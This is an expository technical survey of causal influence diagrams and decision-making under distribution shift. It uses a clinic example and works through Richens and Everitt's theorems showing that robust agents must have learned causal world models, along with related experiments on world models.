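If an agent forgets something that still matters, its diagram is not soluble, and no test for value of information has yet been proved complete for such diagrams. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) begins with an example. An agent sees a coin and makes a first decision, which serves as a note to itself. Later it sees only the note and gets a reward of 1 if it correctly names the side on which the coin landed. The note raises the agent's best expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 0.5. The diagram is not soluble because the best use of the note depends on the rule for writing it, since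 a mark could stand for heads or for tails. None of the existing criteria could settle whether an observation like this note might be material.

Lee and Bareinboim published the strongest existing criterion in 2020. It consists of several conditions that together show an observation to be immaterial. Carey and colleagues prove that one of these conditions is indispensable. They consider diagrams in which every decision can affect the outcome, every observation is d-connected to the outcome given the decision and the agent's other observations at that point, and the condition fails throughout. In any such diagram, each observation is material in at least one model.

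Forgetting complicates their proof because an earlier decision may have access to information that a later one lacks, and can pass it on in a way that makes the observation under study unnecessary. They prevent this by limiting how much a decision can convey. In one model, for example, the hidden variable consists of two random bits, while the earlier decision can only be 0 or 1. Whether Lee and Bareinboim's other conditions are also necessary remains open.

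### Several agents

Influence diagrams can also represent games. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Koller and Milch introduced *multi-agent influence diagrams*, in which each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. These diagrams can compactly represent games that would be intractable in the standard form, a tree with a branch for every sequence of moves. Later researchers brought them closer to structural causal models and called the result *structural causal games*.

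Carey gives another reason to prefer diagrams to trees. A variable may exist in only some branches of a game tree, and then it may be impossible to say what probability distribution it would have after an intervention. In a diagram, every variable exists however the game goes.

The definitions of the four incentives do not apply directly to games because they refer to optimal policies, and in a game the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. A common substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies such that no agent can do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, so an analyst has to specify whether an incentive must exist in all of them or only some. Van Merwijk and colleagues left the extension of their criterion to multi-agent diagrams for future work.

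## Which changes in the environment alter the best decision?

Only some changes in an environment alter the best policy. If a clinic knows from a laboratory test exactly who is ill, an epidemic means more patients to treat, but the clinic has no reason to change its rule for choosing them. If the clinic sees only symptoms, the same epidemic can make it worthwhile to treat people without symptoms. An analyst can tell these two cases apart from the diagram alone.

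### A test for relevant mechanisms

Take a variable V and add a new node M_V to the diagram, with a single arrow M_V → V. The new node represents V's mechanism, so a shift in how V gets its value becomes a change in the value of M_V. The mechanism is *relevant* to a decision D if M_V is d-connected to the utilities that D can affect, given the decision and the agent's observations:

M_V ⊥̸ U^D | Pa_D ∪ {D}

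The test works because the agent's best response to each observation is the decision with the highest expected utility given that observation. If M_V is d-separated from the utility, changing V's mechanism cannot change any of these expected utilities, so the best responses stay the same. If M_V is d-connected to the utility, then for some choice of the other probabilities and utilities, a change in V's mechanism alters the best response.

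In the clinic, the disease passes the test because the path M_Y → Y → U is open as long as the agent cannot see Y. The symptom also passes, which is less obvious because symptoms do no harm in this example. Its path, M_X → X ← Y → U, is open because the symptom is a collider that the agent observes. What a symptom reveals about the disease depends on how the disease produces symptoms. If a laboratory test revealed Y, both paths would be blocked and neither mechanism would be relevant.

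A positive result means only that some shift could change the best policy. With the clinic's original costs, treating only patients with the symptom remains the best policy for any disease rate between about 4.5% and 79%. The clinic should treat nobody below that range and everybody above it. A mechanism can also test positive but never affect the best policy in a particular model. For example, the registration fees affect the clinic's costs but not whom it should treat.

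Koller and Milch devised the test, whose graphical condition they called *s-reachability*, to find out whether the best choice of one decision rule in a game depends on another. Hammond, Fox and colleagues extended this condition from decision rules to the mechanisms of all variables in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). They draw an arrow from each relevant mechanism to the decision rule and call the result a *mechanised graph*, which *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also uses.

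The main example is a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. Because temperament affects the firm's utility and the system cannot observe it, the proportion p of hard-working applicants is relevant to the hiring rule. If everyone goes to university, education reveals nothing about temperament. Hiring is then worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average and rejecting is worth −p, so the firm should hire only if p is above one third. The worker knows their own temperament, which blocks the path from temperament's mechanism, so p is not relevant to the worker's rule once the hiring rule is given. But each side's rule is relevant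 to the other's, so an analyst cannot work out either one first.

Hammond and colleagues also give a broader version of the test, in which a mechanism counts as relevant if it is d-connected to the agent's observations. They do so because a policy can do anything after observations that never occur and still be optimal. Suppose the laboratory test reveals the disease, but the disease has been eradicated. A policy of leaving ill patients untreated is then optimal because there are no ill patients, but it stops being optimal if the disease returns. The narrower test is the right one for policies that make the best choice after every possible observation, including those with probability zero.

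### Shifts in variables that the agent never responds to

Relevance concerns whether the agent should have a different policy, whereas a response incentive keeps the policy fixed and concerns whether changing a variable in a particular case would change the decision.

Richens and Everitt give an example in a diagram with six environment variables. One of them, C₆, is a cause of the utility but not of the decision. No arrows lead from C₆ to anything the agent observes, so no policy can respond to its value. A shift in C₆ can still change which policy is best, because the path from its mechanism through C₆ to the utility contains nothing the agent observes and is therefore open.

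In the clinic example, suppose some patients have an allergy that adds a loss of 1 to the treatment. The allergy has no symptoms and is unrelated to the disease, so giving one patient the allergy or removing it would never change the decision about that patient. But the doctor needs to know how common the allergy is. For a patient with the symptom, the expected loss is 0.9 without treatment, and 0.3 plus the probability of an allergy with treatment. Once more than 60% of patients have the allergy, the clinic should treat nobody.

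If a laboratory test reveals whether a patient has the disease, the agent always responds to the disease, but a change in how common the disease is doesn't change the best response to each test result.

| Variable | Response incentive | Mechanism relevant (narrower test) |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom, when the disease is hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Disease, when a test reveals it | Yes | No |
| Allergy, when it is hidden | No | Yes |

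### Why correlations are not enough

The test shows which mechanisms matter to the best decision. To find the new best policy after a shift, the agent also needs to know how the shift affects the rest of the environment, and correlations in past data may not determine this.

In a 2024 talk, Richens and Everitt described a medical assistant program that learns from the records of people who took painkillers when they felt ill. Its next user takes painkillers all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. For this user, taking a painkiller is not a sign of feeling ill, as it was in the records. The quality of the program's advice depends on whether it can work out what the prescription changes and what stays the same.

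Suppose again that every patient has taken the painkiller that sets X to 0, and that the agent knows this. If the disease causes the symptom, each patient still has the disease with probability 0.5, so the clinic should treat everyone, as before. Its expected loss is then 0.3 instead of 0.5.

Suppose instead that the symptom causes the disease, with the same joint probabilities in the original records. Removing the symptom then prevents most cases, and the probability of disease falls to 0.1, the rate among patients without the symptom. The expected loss is still 0.3 with treatment but 0.1 without it, so the clinic should treat nobody.

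An agent that reverses the arrow has a regret of 0.2 in either world. In the first, it treats nobody and has a loss of 0.5 instead of 0.3. In the second, it treats everyone and has a loss of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

The agent can hedge by treating each patient with probability t, which gives a regret of 0.2(1 − t) in the first world and 0.2t in the second. The best compromise is to treat half of the patients, which gives a regret of 0.1 in both. An agent that knows only the original correlations therefore cannot guarantee a regret below 0.1 after this shift, however many records it has.

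The direction of the arrow matters even if only some patients take the painkiller and the agent cannot tell which ones. If the disease causes the symptom, the agent should treat everyone once more than a third of patients take the painkiller, because too many patients without the symptom are then ill. If the symptom causes the disease, patients without the symptom have the disease with probability 0.1 however many take the painkiller, so the agent should leave them untreated.

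Richens and Everitt point out two ways to find the causal direction, which more records of the same kind cannot reveal. One is to make an additional assumption about the form of the mechanisms, which sometimes makes only one direction fit the data. The other is to use data from after a shift, even if it records only patients' symptoms and not their diagnoses. Suppose a vaccine eliminates the disease. If the disease causes the symptom, the share of patients with the symptom will fall from 50% to 10%, but if the symptom causes the disease, the share will stay at 50%.

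### What a causal model makes possible

An agent that knows the causal model can find the best policy after any shift that someone describes to it. Richens and Everitt state this as a theorem for causal Bayesian networks that are *causally sufficient*, meaning that they include every common cause of their variables. Such a network is enough to identify an optimal policy under every soft intervention, for any utility function that depends only on the decision and the network's variables.

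The proof is a procedure that replaces the tables changed by the shift, then multiplies all the tables together to get the new joint distribution. For each possible observation, it calculates the expected utility of every decision and chooses the decision with the highest.

The new strain of the disease produces the symptom in only 60% of cases, so the proportion of patients who are ill without the symptom is now 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The proportion who are healthy without it is still 0.45. A patient without the symptom therefore has the disease with probability 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. This is just above the treatment cost of 0.3, so the clinic should now treat everyone. An agent with the causal model can work this out before seeing any patients with the new strain.

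The agent can also use the same model when its goal changes. If the strain were the original one and the penalty for treatment fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the agent could conclude without new data that it should treat everyone, since even patients without the symptom have a 0.1 probability of disease.

The theorem also covers approximate models. If every entry in the model's probability tables is within a small ε of its true value, the agent can find policies whose regret grows only in proportion to ε. Each probability in the joint distribution is a product of table entries, so its error is roughly proportional to ε, and so is the error in each expected utility. If the agent's estimates are all within kε of the true expected utilities, for some constant k, its choice falls short of the best decision by at most 2kε. In the worst case, it overrates its choice by kε and underrates the best decision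 by the same amount.

In the example of the new strain, an agent that believed 65% of ill patients had the symptom would estimate that a patient without it has a 0.28 probability of disease. It would wrongly leave these patients untreated, but its regret would be only 0.005. A small error in the model can reverse a decision only if the options are nearly equal in value.

The theorem describes what information is enough to find the best decision, but it has limits as a method for building agents. The agent must know which shift has occurred, and the calculation may be impractical in a large network because the number of combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of variables. The mechanism test can reduce the work by showing which tables do not affect the decision.

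### Carrying knowledge from one setting to another

For exact models, Richens and Everitt describe the result as well known and credit it to work by Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl on *transportability*. This theory concerns when knowledge from one setting, the source, can be used to draw conclusions about another, the target. The knowledge may be incomplete, and can include the causal graph, observations and experimental results from the source, and partial information about the target. The aim is to find necessary and sufficient conditions for working out the expected utility of a decision in the target.

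Suppose a second clinic opens in a region where the disease has a different prevalence but produces symptoms in the same way. Nobody there has been diagnosed yet, and the clinic knows only that 82% of its patients have the symptom. The graph Y → X shows how to combine this figure with the first clinic's records. If a proportion p of patients are ill, the proportion with the symptom is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.82 gives p = 0.9. A patient without the symptom then has the disease with probability 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, so the second clinic should treat everyone.

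With the wrong graph, the clinic would carry over the wrong quantity. If the symptom caused the disease, the two clinics could share the same probability of disease given the symptom, and patients without the symptom would still have the disease with probability 0.1. A clinic that assumed this would leave those patients untreated, for a regret of 0.18 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.036.

According to Richens and Everitt, Bareinboim and Pearl consider the problem of transportability essentially solved when all of the analyst's assumptions can be expressed as a causal graph. Because the theory assumes a causal graph, it cannot show that an agent needs a causal model. A neural network may rely on other regularities, such as a bias toward simple functions, and these may be good enough for many tasks. Transportability would imply that robust agents must use causal knowledge only if we assumed they had no other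 kind. Richens and Everitt's converse theorem does not need this assumption.

### Does building in a causal graph help in practice?

If a causal model is enough for good decisions after a shift, giving a learning system a causal graph might help. Two studies from 2026 tried this and got mixed results with *world models*, which here are neural networks that predict how an environment will change from its current state and the actions taken in it.

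In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) extended eight existing world models with a layer that learns a causal graph. They tested each model in four simulated environments by changing something in the current state, such as an object's position or velocity, and simulating what would happen next. The model then had to pick the correct result from a set of candidates. This tests predictions after interventions, but not decisions.

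The layer improved the rate of correct first choices in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and environment, made no difference in one and reduced it in ten. The largest gains were in a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, where the average rate rose from about 12% to 24%. For two of the eight models, it rose from around 11% to 41%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the causal graph, because the models with the extra layer were also trained differently, in three stages. When Ding and colleagues tested the components separately on one model in the gravity simulation, the rate was 11.5% for the original model, 31% for the full method and 27.67% for the full method without the causal layer, so most of the gain in that test remained without the layer. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since the same model with the layer scored only 15% in the main comparison.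 The causal layer could also be trained using the simulator's true state, which gave it information that the original models may not have had.

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) separated the effect of the graph from the effect of the training data. They trained world models on recordings of several agents working together in simulated environments. In one environment, the agents had to open two doors in the right order, and in another they had to get past each other in a narrow corridor. The agents in the original recordings followed expert policies, so a model could easily confuse the effect of an action with the circumstances in which experts chose it. To counter this, the researchers made each agent act at random some of the time.

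They then used a causal discovery algorithm to estimate which earlier quantities affected which later ones, and turned the result into a *mask*, which controls how much each input to the network counts. For comparison, they trained a model on the same data without a mask.

More random actions in the data gave the models more accurate graphs and also improved their predictions when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways, reducing prediction errors by up to a factor of 100. Models with more accurate graphs therefore tended to predict better, but across 1,240 trained models, this relationship disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues compared models with the same amount of randomness in their data. When the models could observe the whole environment, those without a graph did as well as those with one.

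This doesn't conflict with the sufficiency theorem. A network that sees the same state followed by many different actions can learn the effects of those actions without being given a graph. But learning from random actions can take a lot of data. For environments with a finite number of states, Ghosh and colleagues prove an error bound under which the amount of data needed grows as σ⁻ⁿ, where σ is the proportion of random actions and n is the number of agents. With four agents, halving the randomness requires 16 times as much data. Too much randomness can also keep agents from reaching important situations. In the narrow corridor, agents acting almost entirely at random reached only 13% of the situations in which they needed to coordinate.

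The mask did help when the models could see only part of the environment and when the layout changed, such as when the researchers stretched the room with the two doors. The models performed worse with an incorrect mask than with no mask.

The finding about full observation also had an exception. Ghosh and colleagues trained models on ordinary noughts and crosses, in which the whole board is visible, and then broke the rules by letting a player move twice in a row or letting O go first. Models with a causal mask predicted the results of these illegal moves as accurately as those of legal ones. Models without a mask did badly, and more randomness in the training data made them worse. The random moves had varied where the players put their marks but never whose turn it was, so these models had learned to link the player to the state of the board. The causal graph ruled out that link, which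 the training data could not do.

The researchers also had an agent use these models to plan its moves, which is closer to the situation in the theorem. They measured regret as how much the chosen move reduced the value of the game. When O went first, the agent whose model had a causal mask did nearly as well as one that knew the true rules. Without the mask, the agent's predictions departed from the real game within a few moves, and looking further ahead did not improve its choices. In another version, marks fell to the bottom of the board. All of the models failed there, including one with the correct graph for the original game, because they could not have learned the new rule from their training.

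## Must an agent that adapts well have learned a causal model?

A causal model is enough for choosing well after any shift that someone describes, but an agent might not need one. In the experiments with world models, for example, networks that saw the whole environment did as well without a causal graph as with one. Richens and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent does need a causal model to decide well after every shift in a large set. Anyone who knew what such an agent would do after each shift could work out the causal model of its environment from those decisions.

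*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea that good control requires a model to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem, read strictly, shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and such a function can be trivial. They describe their own result as a more precise, causal version of the theorem.

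The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition behind the proof. To keep its utility high whatever happens to the environment, an agent must account for how the utility depends on its direct causes, how those causes depend on their own causes, and so on, back through everything that affects the utility.

### The two theorems

A hypothetical observer can describe any shift σ to the agent and see which policy π_σ it returns. The set of shifts, Σ, contains every mixture of local interventions on the chance variables. The observer can also hide some or all of the usual observations from the agent. The observer knows which chance variables exist and how the utility depends on its parents, but doesn't know the causal graph or any probabilities, and never sees the value of a chance variable.

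Both theorems assume that the task is unmediated, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect its environment, and that no single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to mediated tasks.

Theorem 1 is about an agent that chooses optimally after every shift. For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet the two assumptions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution over all the ancestors of the utility. In symbols, for almost all M = (G, P):

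{π*_σ(d | pa_D)}, taken over all σ in Σ, identifies G and P over Anc_U

where Anc_U is the set of ancestors of the utility. In the clinic, the observer would recover how common the disease is, how often ill and healthy patients have the symptom, and which way the arrow runs. The observer could then calculate the effect of any intervention on these variables, but could not answer every counterfactual question. The theorem also leaves out variables that are not ancestors of the utility. If patients' eye colour affects neither their health nor the doctor's decision, the doctor can decide perfectly without knowing anything about it.

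Theorem 2 allows the agent to make mistakes, as long as its regret never exceeds δ:

E^π_σ[U] ≥ E^π*_σ[U] − δ for every σ in Σ

The policies then identify an approximate model M′ = (P′, G′), in which every table entry is close to the true one:

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is much smaller than the best achievable expected utility. The graph G′ contains no false arrows, but it may lack some true arrows that represent weak effects.

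"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. The probabilities and utilities in a diagram are a list of numbers, and the theorems can fail only if those numbers exactly satisfy one of certain polynomial equations. The solutions of each equation have zero volume in the space of all possible lists, so a list drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

There are exceptions. Suppose an untreated case of the disease always causes a loss of 1 in people without a certain gene, but causes a loss of either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, in people with it. The gene affects the utility, but the average loss is 1 with or without it, so no optimal decision depends on how common the gene is. The observer could not learn its frequency from the agent's choices.

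### Finding the point at which the agent switches

A single decision reveals little about an agent's beliefs. If an agent bets that a coin will land heads, we can infer that it should consider heads more likely than tails, but not how much more likely. The proof depends on finding situations in which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Their expected utilities are then equal, which gives the observer an equation to solve.

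Suppose an agent has to guess, without seeing anything first, whether a variable Y is 0 or 1. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Another variable, X, causes Y. The probability that Y is 0 is 0.7 when X is 0 and 0.1 when X is 1. The observer knows none of this. These numbers come from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, though in their version the agent's decision also affects X.

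The observer first asks what the agent would guess under the shift do(X = 0), and the agent answers 0. The observer then looks for a second shift under which 1 would be the best guess. The observer can choose do(Y = 1) without knowing anything about the environment, because that shift makes 1 the right answer.

Next, the observer mixes the two shifts, applying do(X = 0) with probability q and do(Y = 1) with probability 1 − q. A guess of 0 is right with probability 0.7q, and a guess of 1 with probability 1 − 0.7q. The two guesses are equally good when 0.7q = 1/2, or q = 5/7. The agent guesses 1 below this value and 0 above it.

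The observer sees the agent switch guesses at q = 5/7 and uses this to calculate p, the unknown probability that Y is 0 under do(X = 0). The two guesses are equally good at the switch point, so pq = 1 − pq, which gives p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

The observer now does the same for do(X = 1). The agent guesses 1, so the observer mixes the shift with do(Y = 0). A guess of 1 is right with probability 0.9q, and the agent switches at q = 5/9. The probability that Y is 1 under do(X = 1) is therefore 1/(2 × 5/9) = 0.9, so the probability that Y is 0 is 0.1. This differs from the earlier 0.7, so the observer concludes that X causes Y.

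The method works the same way for other utilities and for more than two decisions. Under the first shift, σ, the agent chooses decision d₁. The second shift, σ′, fixes every chance variable at values for which some other decision, d₂, is best. Such values must exist, because otherwise d₁ would be best for every distribution of the environment, which the second assumption rules out. The observer can find these values from the utility function alone.

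Under a mixture of σ with weight q and σ′ with weight 1 − q, the expected utility of each decision is a weighted average, so its graph against q is a straight line. The agent always picks the decision with the highest line. As q increases from 0, it starts with d₂ and at some point switches to another decision, d₃, which need not be d₁ if there are more than two options. Let Δ₀ be the advantage of d₂ over d₃ under σ′, which the observer can read off the utility function, and let Q be its unknown advantage under σ. At the switching weight, q_crit, the two decisions are equally good:

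q_crit Q + (1 − q_crit) Δ₀ = 0

so that

Q = Δ₀ (1 − 1/q_crit)

In the first step of the guessing game, Δ₀ is 1 and q_crit is 5/7, so Q is −0.4. Under do(X = 0), a guess of 1 earns 0.3 on average and a guess of 0 earns 0.7, so the difference is indeed −0.4.

The formula assumes the observer can locate the switch exactly. Richens and Everitt's algorithm estimates its location by drawing many values of q at random between 0 and 1 and counting how often the agent still chooses d₂. With 1,000 draws, the typical error in the first switching weight of the guessing game would be about 0.014. If the agent makes no mistakes, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the switch would be much faster.

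### Working outward from the utility

The observer still doesn't know how often X is 0 when nobody intervenes. Suppose the true figure is 80%. Now that the observer knows how Y depends on X, it can work out this figure from the agent's guesses about Y.

This time the first shift changes nothing. Y is then 0 with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the agent guesses 0. When the observer mixes this with do(Y = 1), the agent switches at q = 1/(2 × 0.58) = 25/29, and the observer concludes that Y is naturally 0 with probability 0.58. If X is 0 with probability r, then 0.7r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.58, so r = 0.8.

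| First shift | Second shift | Agent switches at | Observer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | do(Y = 1) | q = 5/7 | P(Y = 0 given X = 0) = 0.7 |
| do(X = 1) | do(Y = 0) | q = 5/9 | P(Y = 0 given X = 1) = 0.1 |
| None | do(Y = 1) | q = 25/29 | P(X = 0) = 0.8 |

The observer now has the complete causal model of the guessing game. The arrow cannot also run from Y to X, since that would create a cycle.

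The general proof follows the same order. The observer knows the utility's parents from the utility function and starts with one of them, C₁. To find C₁'s table, the observer hides all of the agent's observations and fixes every chance variable except C₁. C₁'s distribution then depends only on the fixed values of its parents, so each switching point gives an entry in the table.

The observer can also use the same queries to identify the parents of C₁. The observer changes one of the fixed variables and keeps the others constant. If the probabilities for C₁ ever change, that variable is a parent of C₁. An indirect cause could not produce such a change, because the observer has fixed all the variables through which it would act.

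If C₁ has more than two possible values, one equation is not enough to find all their probabilities. Suppose a symptom can be absent, mild or severe. The observer can use a local intervention that leaves mild symptoms as they are and changes severe ones to absent. The equation then contains only the probability of a mild symptom. A similar intervention isolates the probability of a severe symptom.

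The observer then moves on to the parents of C₁, then to their parents, and so on. At each step, the observer leaves alone the variable under study, C_k, and the variables on a path from it to the utility, whose tables are already known. Let β(c) be the advantage of d₂ over d₃ when C_k has the value c, which the observer can calculate from these known tables. If the local intervention leaves only two possible values, c′ and c″, then

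P(c′ | pa) = (Q − β(c″)) / (β(c′) − β(c″))

For X in the guessing game, Q is 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16, β(0) is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and β(1) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The formula gives (−0.16 − 0.8)/(−0.4 − 0.8) = 0.8, as before. The denominator is zero only if β(0) = β(1), meaning that the difference between d₂ and d₃ is the same for both values of X, and "almost all" excludes this case.

This procedure shows what the policies contain, but carrying it out would take a lot of work. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the observer would have to consider 2¹⁹, or 524,288, settings of the other variables to find the complete table for a single parent of the utility. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm can save some of this work if the observer already knows the parents of certain variables.

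### Recovering the clinic from its treatment decisions

Some variables affect the utility only because the agent sees them. The symptom in the clinic is one of these, so an observer who always hid it from the doctor could never learn how often it occurs.

The observer begins with the disease, which affects the utility directly, and hides the symptom for now. Without a shift, half of the patients are ill and the doctor treats everyone, whereas under do(Y = 0) nobody is ill and the doctor treats nobody. In a mixture with weight q on the unshifted clinic, a patient is ill with probability 0.5q, and treatment is worthwhile once this exceeds 0.3. The doctor switches to treating everyone at q = 0.6, so the observer calculates that the probability of disease without a shift is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

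Setting the symptom to 0 or 1 in the first shift leaves the switching point at 0.6, so the symptom doesn't cause the disease. If it did, and the joint probabilities were the same as in the clinic's records, do(X = 1) would raise the probability of disease to 0.9 and the doctor would switch at q = 1/3.

The observer now lets the doctor see the symptom again and asks about patients who have it. In the first shift, do(Y = 1), everyone is ill and the symptom occurs as often as it normally does in ill patients. In the second, everyone is healthy but has the symptom. Treating an ill patient improves the outcome by 0.7, and treating a healthy one worsens it by 0.3. If s is the probability of the symptom in ill patients, the doctor should treat patients with the symptom once 0.7qs exceeds 0.3(1 − q). The doctor switches at q = 10/31, or about 0.32, which gives s = 0.9.

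To find the probability s′ of the symptom in healthy patients, the observer exchanges the roles of illness and health. In the first shift everyone is healthy, and in the second everyone is ill and has the symptom. The doctor now stops treating at q = 70/73, or about 0.96. At that point 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3qs′, so s′ = 0.1. The symptom is more common under do(Y = 1) than under do(Y = 0), so the disease causes it.

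The observer has now recovered the whole model of the clinic without examining any patients. The shifts don't have to take place, as long as the doctor can say what the best treatment would be if they did. The figures of 50%, 90% and 10% must therefore come from what the doctor already knows.

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model in the sense that its policies are *informationally equivalent* to the model. Each can be calculated from the other, given the utility function. This equivalence does not show whether the agent contains anything organised like a causal model. Their conclusion is strongest for an agent that adapts without further training. An agent that had to try out treatments after each shift and watch the results could get some of the information from those trials.

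Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, which cures some diseases and has side effects. A doctor who can make good decisions there from the start, and after any other shift of this kind, must have a good idea of how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms. The same would be true of a medical AI system with this ability.

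### What changes if the agent makes mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. In the guessing game, a guess of 1 earns 1 − 1.4q more than a guess of 0 under the mixture of do(X = 0) and do(Y = 1). If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it can choose either guess whenever this difference is between −0.05 and 0.05. An agent that switches only once could therefore switch anywhere from q = 0.679 to q = 0.75. An observer using the same formula as before would then estimate a probability between 0.667 and 0.737, when the true value is 0.7.

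The observer doesn't know how far off the agent is, so the range they can be sure of is wider. If the agent switches at 0.75, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.633 to 0.7, and if it switches at 0.679, anywhere from 0.7 to 0.774. In the worst case, the limits of this range are about twice as far from the true value as the estimate can be. Richens and Everitt derive the same factor of two in general. For small δ, the estimate of Q is off by at most about δ(1 − Q/Δ₀), and the guaranteed limits are off by at most about twice that.

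The observer can still tell that X causes Y. By the same calculation, the guaranteed range for the second probability, whose true value is 0.1, always lies between 0.005 and 0.186. That range doesn't overlap with the range for the first probability, so the two probabilities must be different.

If the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.66, the ranges could overlap. For an agent that switched at exactly the right weights, they would be 0.665 to 0.735 and 0.627 to 0.693. With overlapping ranges, the observer could not rule out that X has no effect on Y, so they would leave the arrow out. The approximate graph may therefore miss weak effects, but it never contains false ones.

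Errors can grow as the observer works outward. To find how often X is 0, the observer has to divide by 0.6, the difference that X makes to the probability that Y is 0. Even if the observer knows exactly how Y depends on X, a regret of up to 0.05 allows estimates from about 0.754 to 0.851 when the true value is 0.8. If X made a difference of only 0.1, the division would multiply the error by ten. The error bound is still proportional to δ when δ is small enough, but the factor can be large for variables that affect the utility weakly or through a long chain. A low regret therefore guarantees an accurate model of the strong influences on the utility, but the model of the other influences may be poor.

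### Extracting the graph from simulated agents

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, joined by an arrow, and an agent that chose between two decisions without seeing either variable. The arrow's direction, the probabilities and the utilities were all random.

In one possible application, doctors can cure two diseases but cannot detect them directly. A doctor decides whether to give patients a painkiller, whose benefit depends on which of the diseases they have. Researchers could cure one disease, see how the doctor's prescriptions change, and work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other. Methods for discovering causes normally require measurements of many variables, but here the researchers would need only the doctor's decisions.

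To simulate an imperfect agent, Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision after each shift. If the other decision was also within the regret bound, the agent chose between the two at random. They expressed the bound as a percentage of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. In the guessing game this difference is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, so a regret of 0.05 is about 31% of it.

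With a bound of 30%, the procedure found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for a random guess. The researchers also measured the average and worst-case errors in the joint probabilities of X and Y. The errors in both the graph and the probabilities appeared to grow less than proportionally as the bound increased. In a few environments, sampling error led to impossible probabilities, and the researchers replaced those results with a random guess.

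The simulation was probably easier than the worst case that Theorem 2 covers. An agent that chooses at random whenever both decisions are acceptable errs about equally often on either side of the true switching point, so many of its errors cancel out. An agent that always switched late would mislead the observer more.

The simulated agents also based their decisions on the true model of each environment. The results therefore show that an observer can extract a causal graph from imperfect decisions, at least with two variables, but they are not evidence about how much causal knowledge trained systems have.

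### How this differs from the causal hierarchy theorem

The *causal hierarchy theorem*, by Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard, concerns Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals. For almost every structural causal model, even complete knowledge of one level is not enough to answer some questions at the next.

The clinic's records fit an arrow in either direction, which illustrates the gap between the first two levels. There is usually a gap between the second and third levels too, but not always. If X is a fair coin toss and Y always copies X, experiments that set X also answer every counterfactual question about the two variables.

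Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related result using topology instead of probability. They show that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of structural causal models, meaning a set that is negligibly small in a topological sense.

Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate the gap between observing and intervening for Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions change the state of its environment from one step to the next. They construct two models that give the same observations but respond differently to interventions, and another two that respond to interventions in the same way but give different observations. The second pair shows that experiments on an agent's actions don't always reveal what would have been observed without them.

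Theorem 1 is needed because the hierarchy theorem doesn't imply that an agent must have a causal model to adapt. Richens and Everitt give several reasons. The hierarchy theorem shows that observations are not enough to answer *every* causal question, but an agent may need answers to only a few of them to decide well. The theorem also concerns what can be learned from observations alone, whereas many agents learn by acting and seeing what happens. And neither the theorem nor the theory of transportability rules out that an agent could rely on non-causal regularities instead.

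Neither Theorem 1 nor the hierarchy theorem implies the other. The hierarchy theorem shows that observational data are almost always too little to determine the effects of interventions. Theorem 1 shows that the best policies after every shift are almost always enough to determine the effects of all interventions on the utility's ancestors, including the effects of one hidden variable on another. These policies are enough even though they contain only a small part of the information about interventions, since they depend on how a single variable, the utility, responds.

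Theorem 1 and the sufficiency theorem together also imply that if an agent decides optimally for one goal after every shift, its policies contain enough information to find the best policy for any other goal that depends only on the decision and the same variables.

### Consequences for transfer learning

In *transfer learning*, a system trains on data from one or more source settings and must then perform well in a different target setting, from which it has little or no data. Theorems 1 and 2 limit what any such method can guarantee.

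Suppose two different causal models fit all of the available data equally well. A learning algorithm given these data will return the same policies whichever model is true. If those policies were optimal after every shift in both cases, applying the procedure to them would recover the true model in both cases. But the procedure returns only one model from the same policies, so they cannot be optimal after every shift in both cases. The same argument works for approximate models. If the two models differ in some table entry by more than the sum of the error bounds that a regret of δ allows for each, no single estimate can be within both bounds, so no algorithm can keep its regret within δ in both cases.

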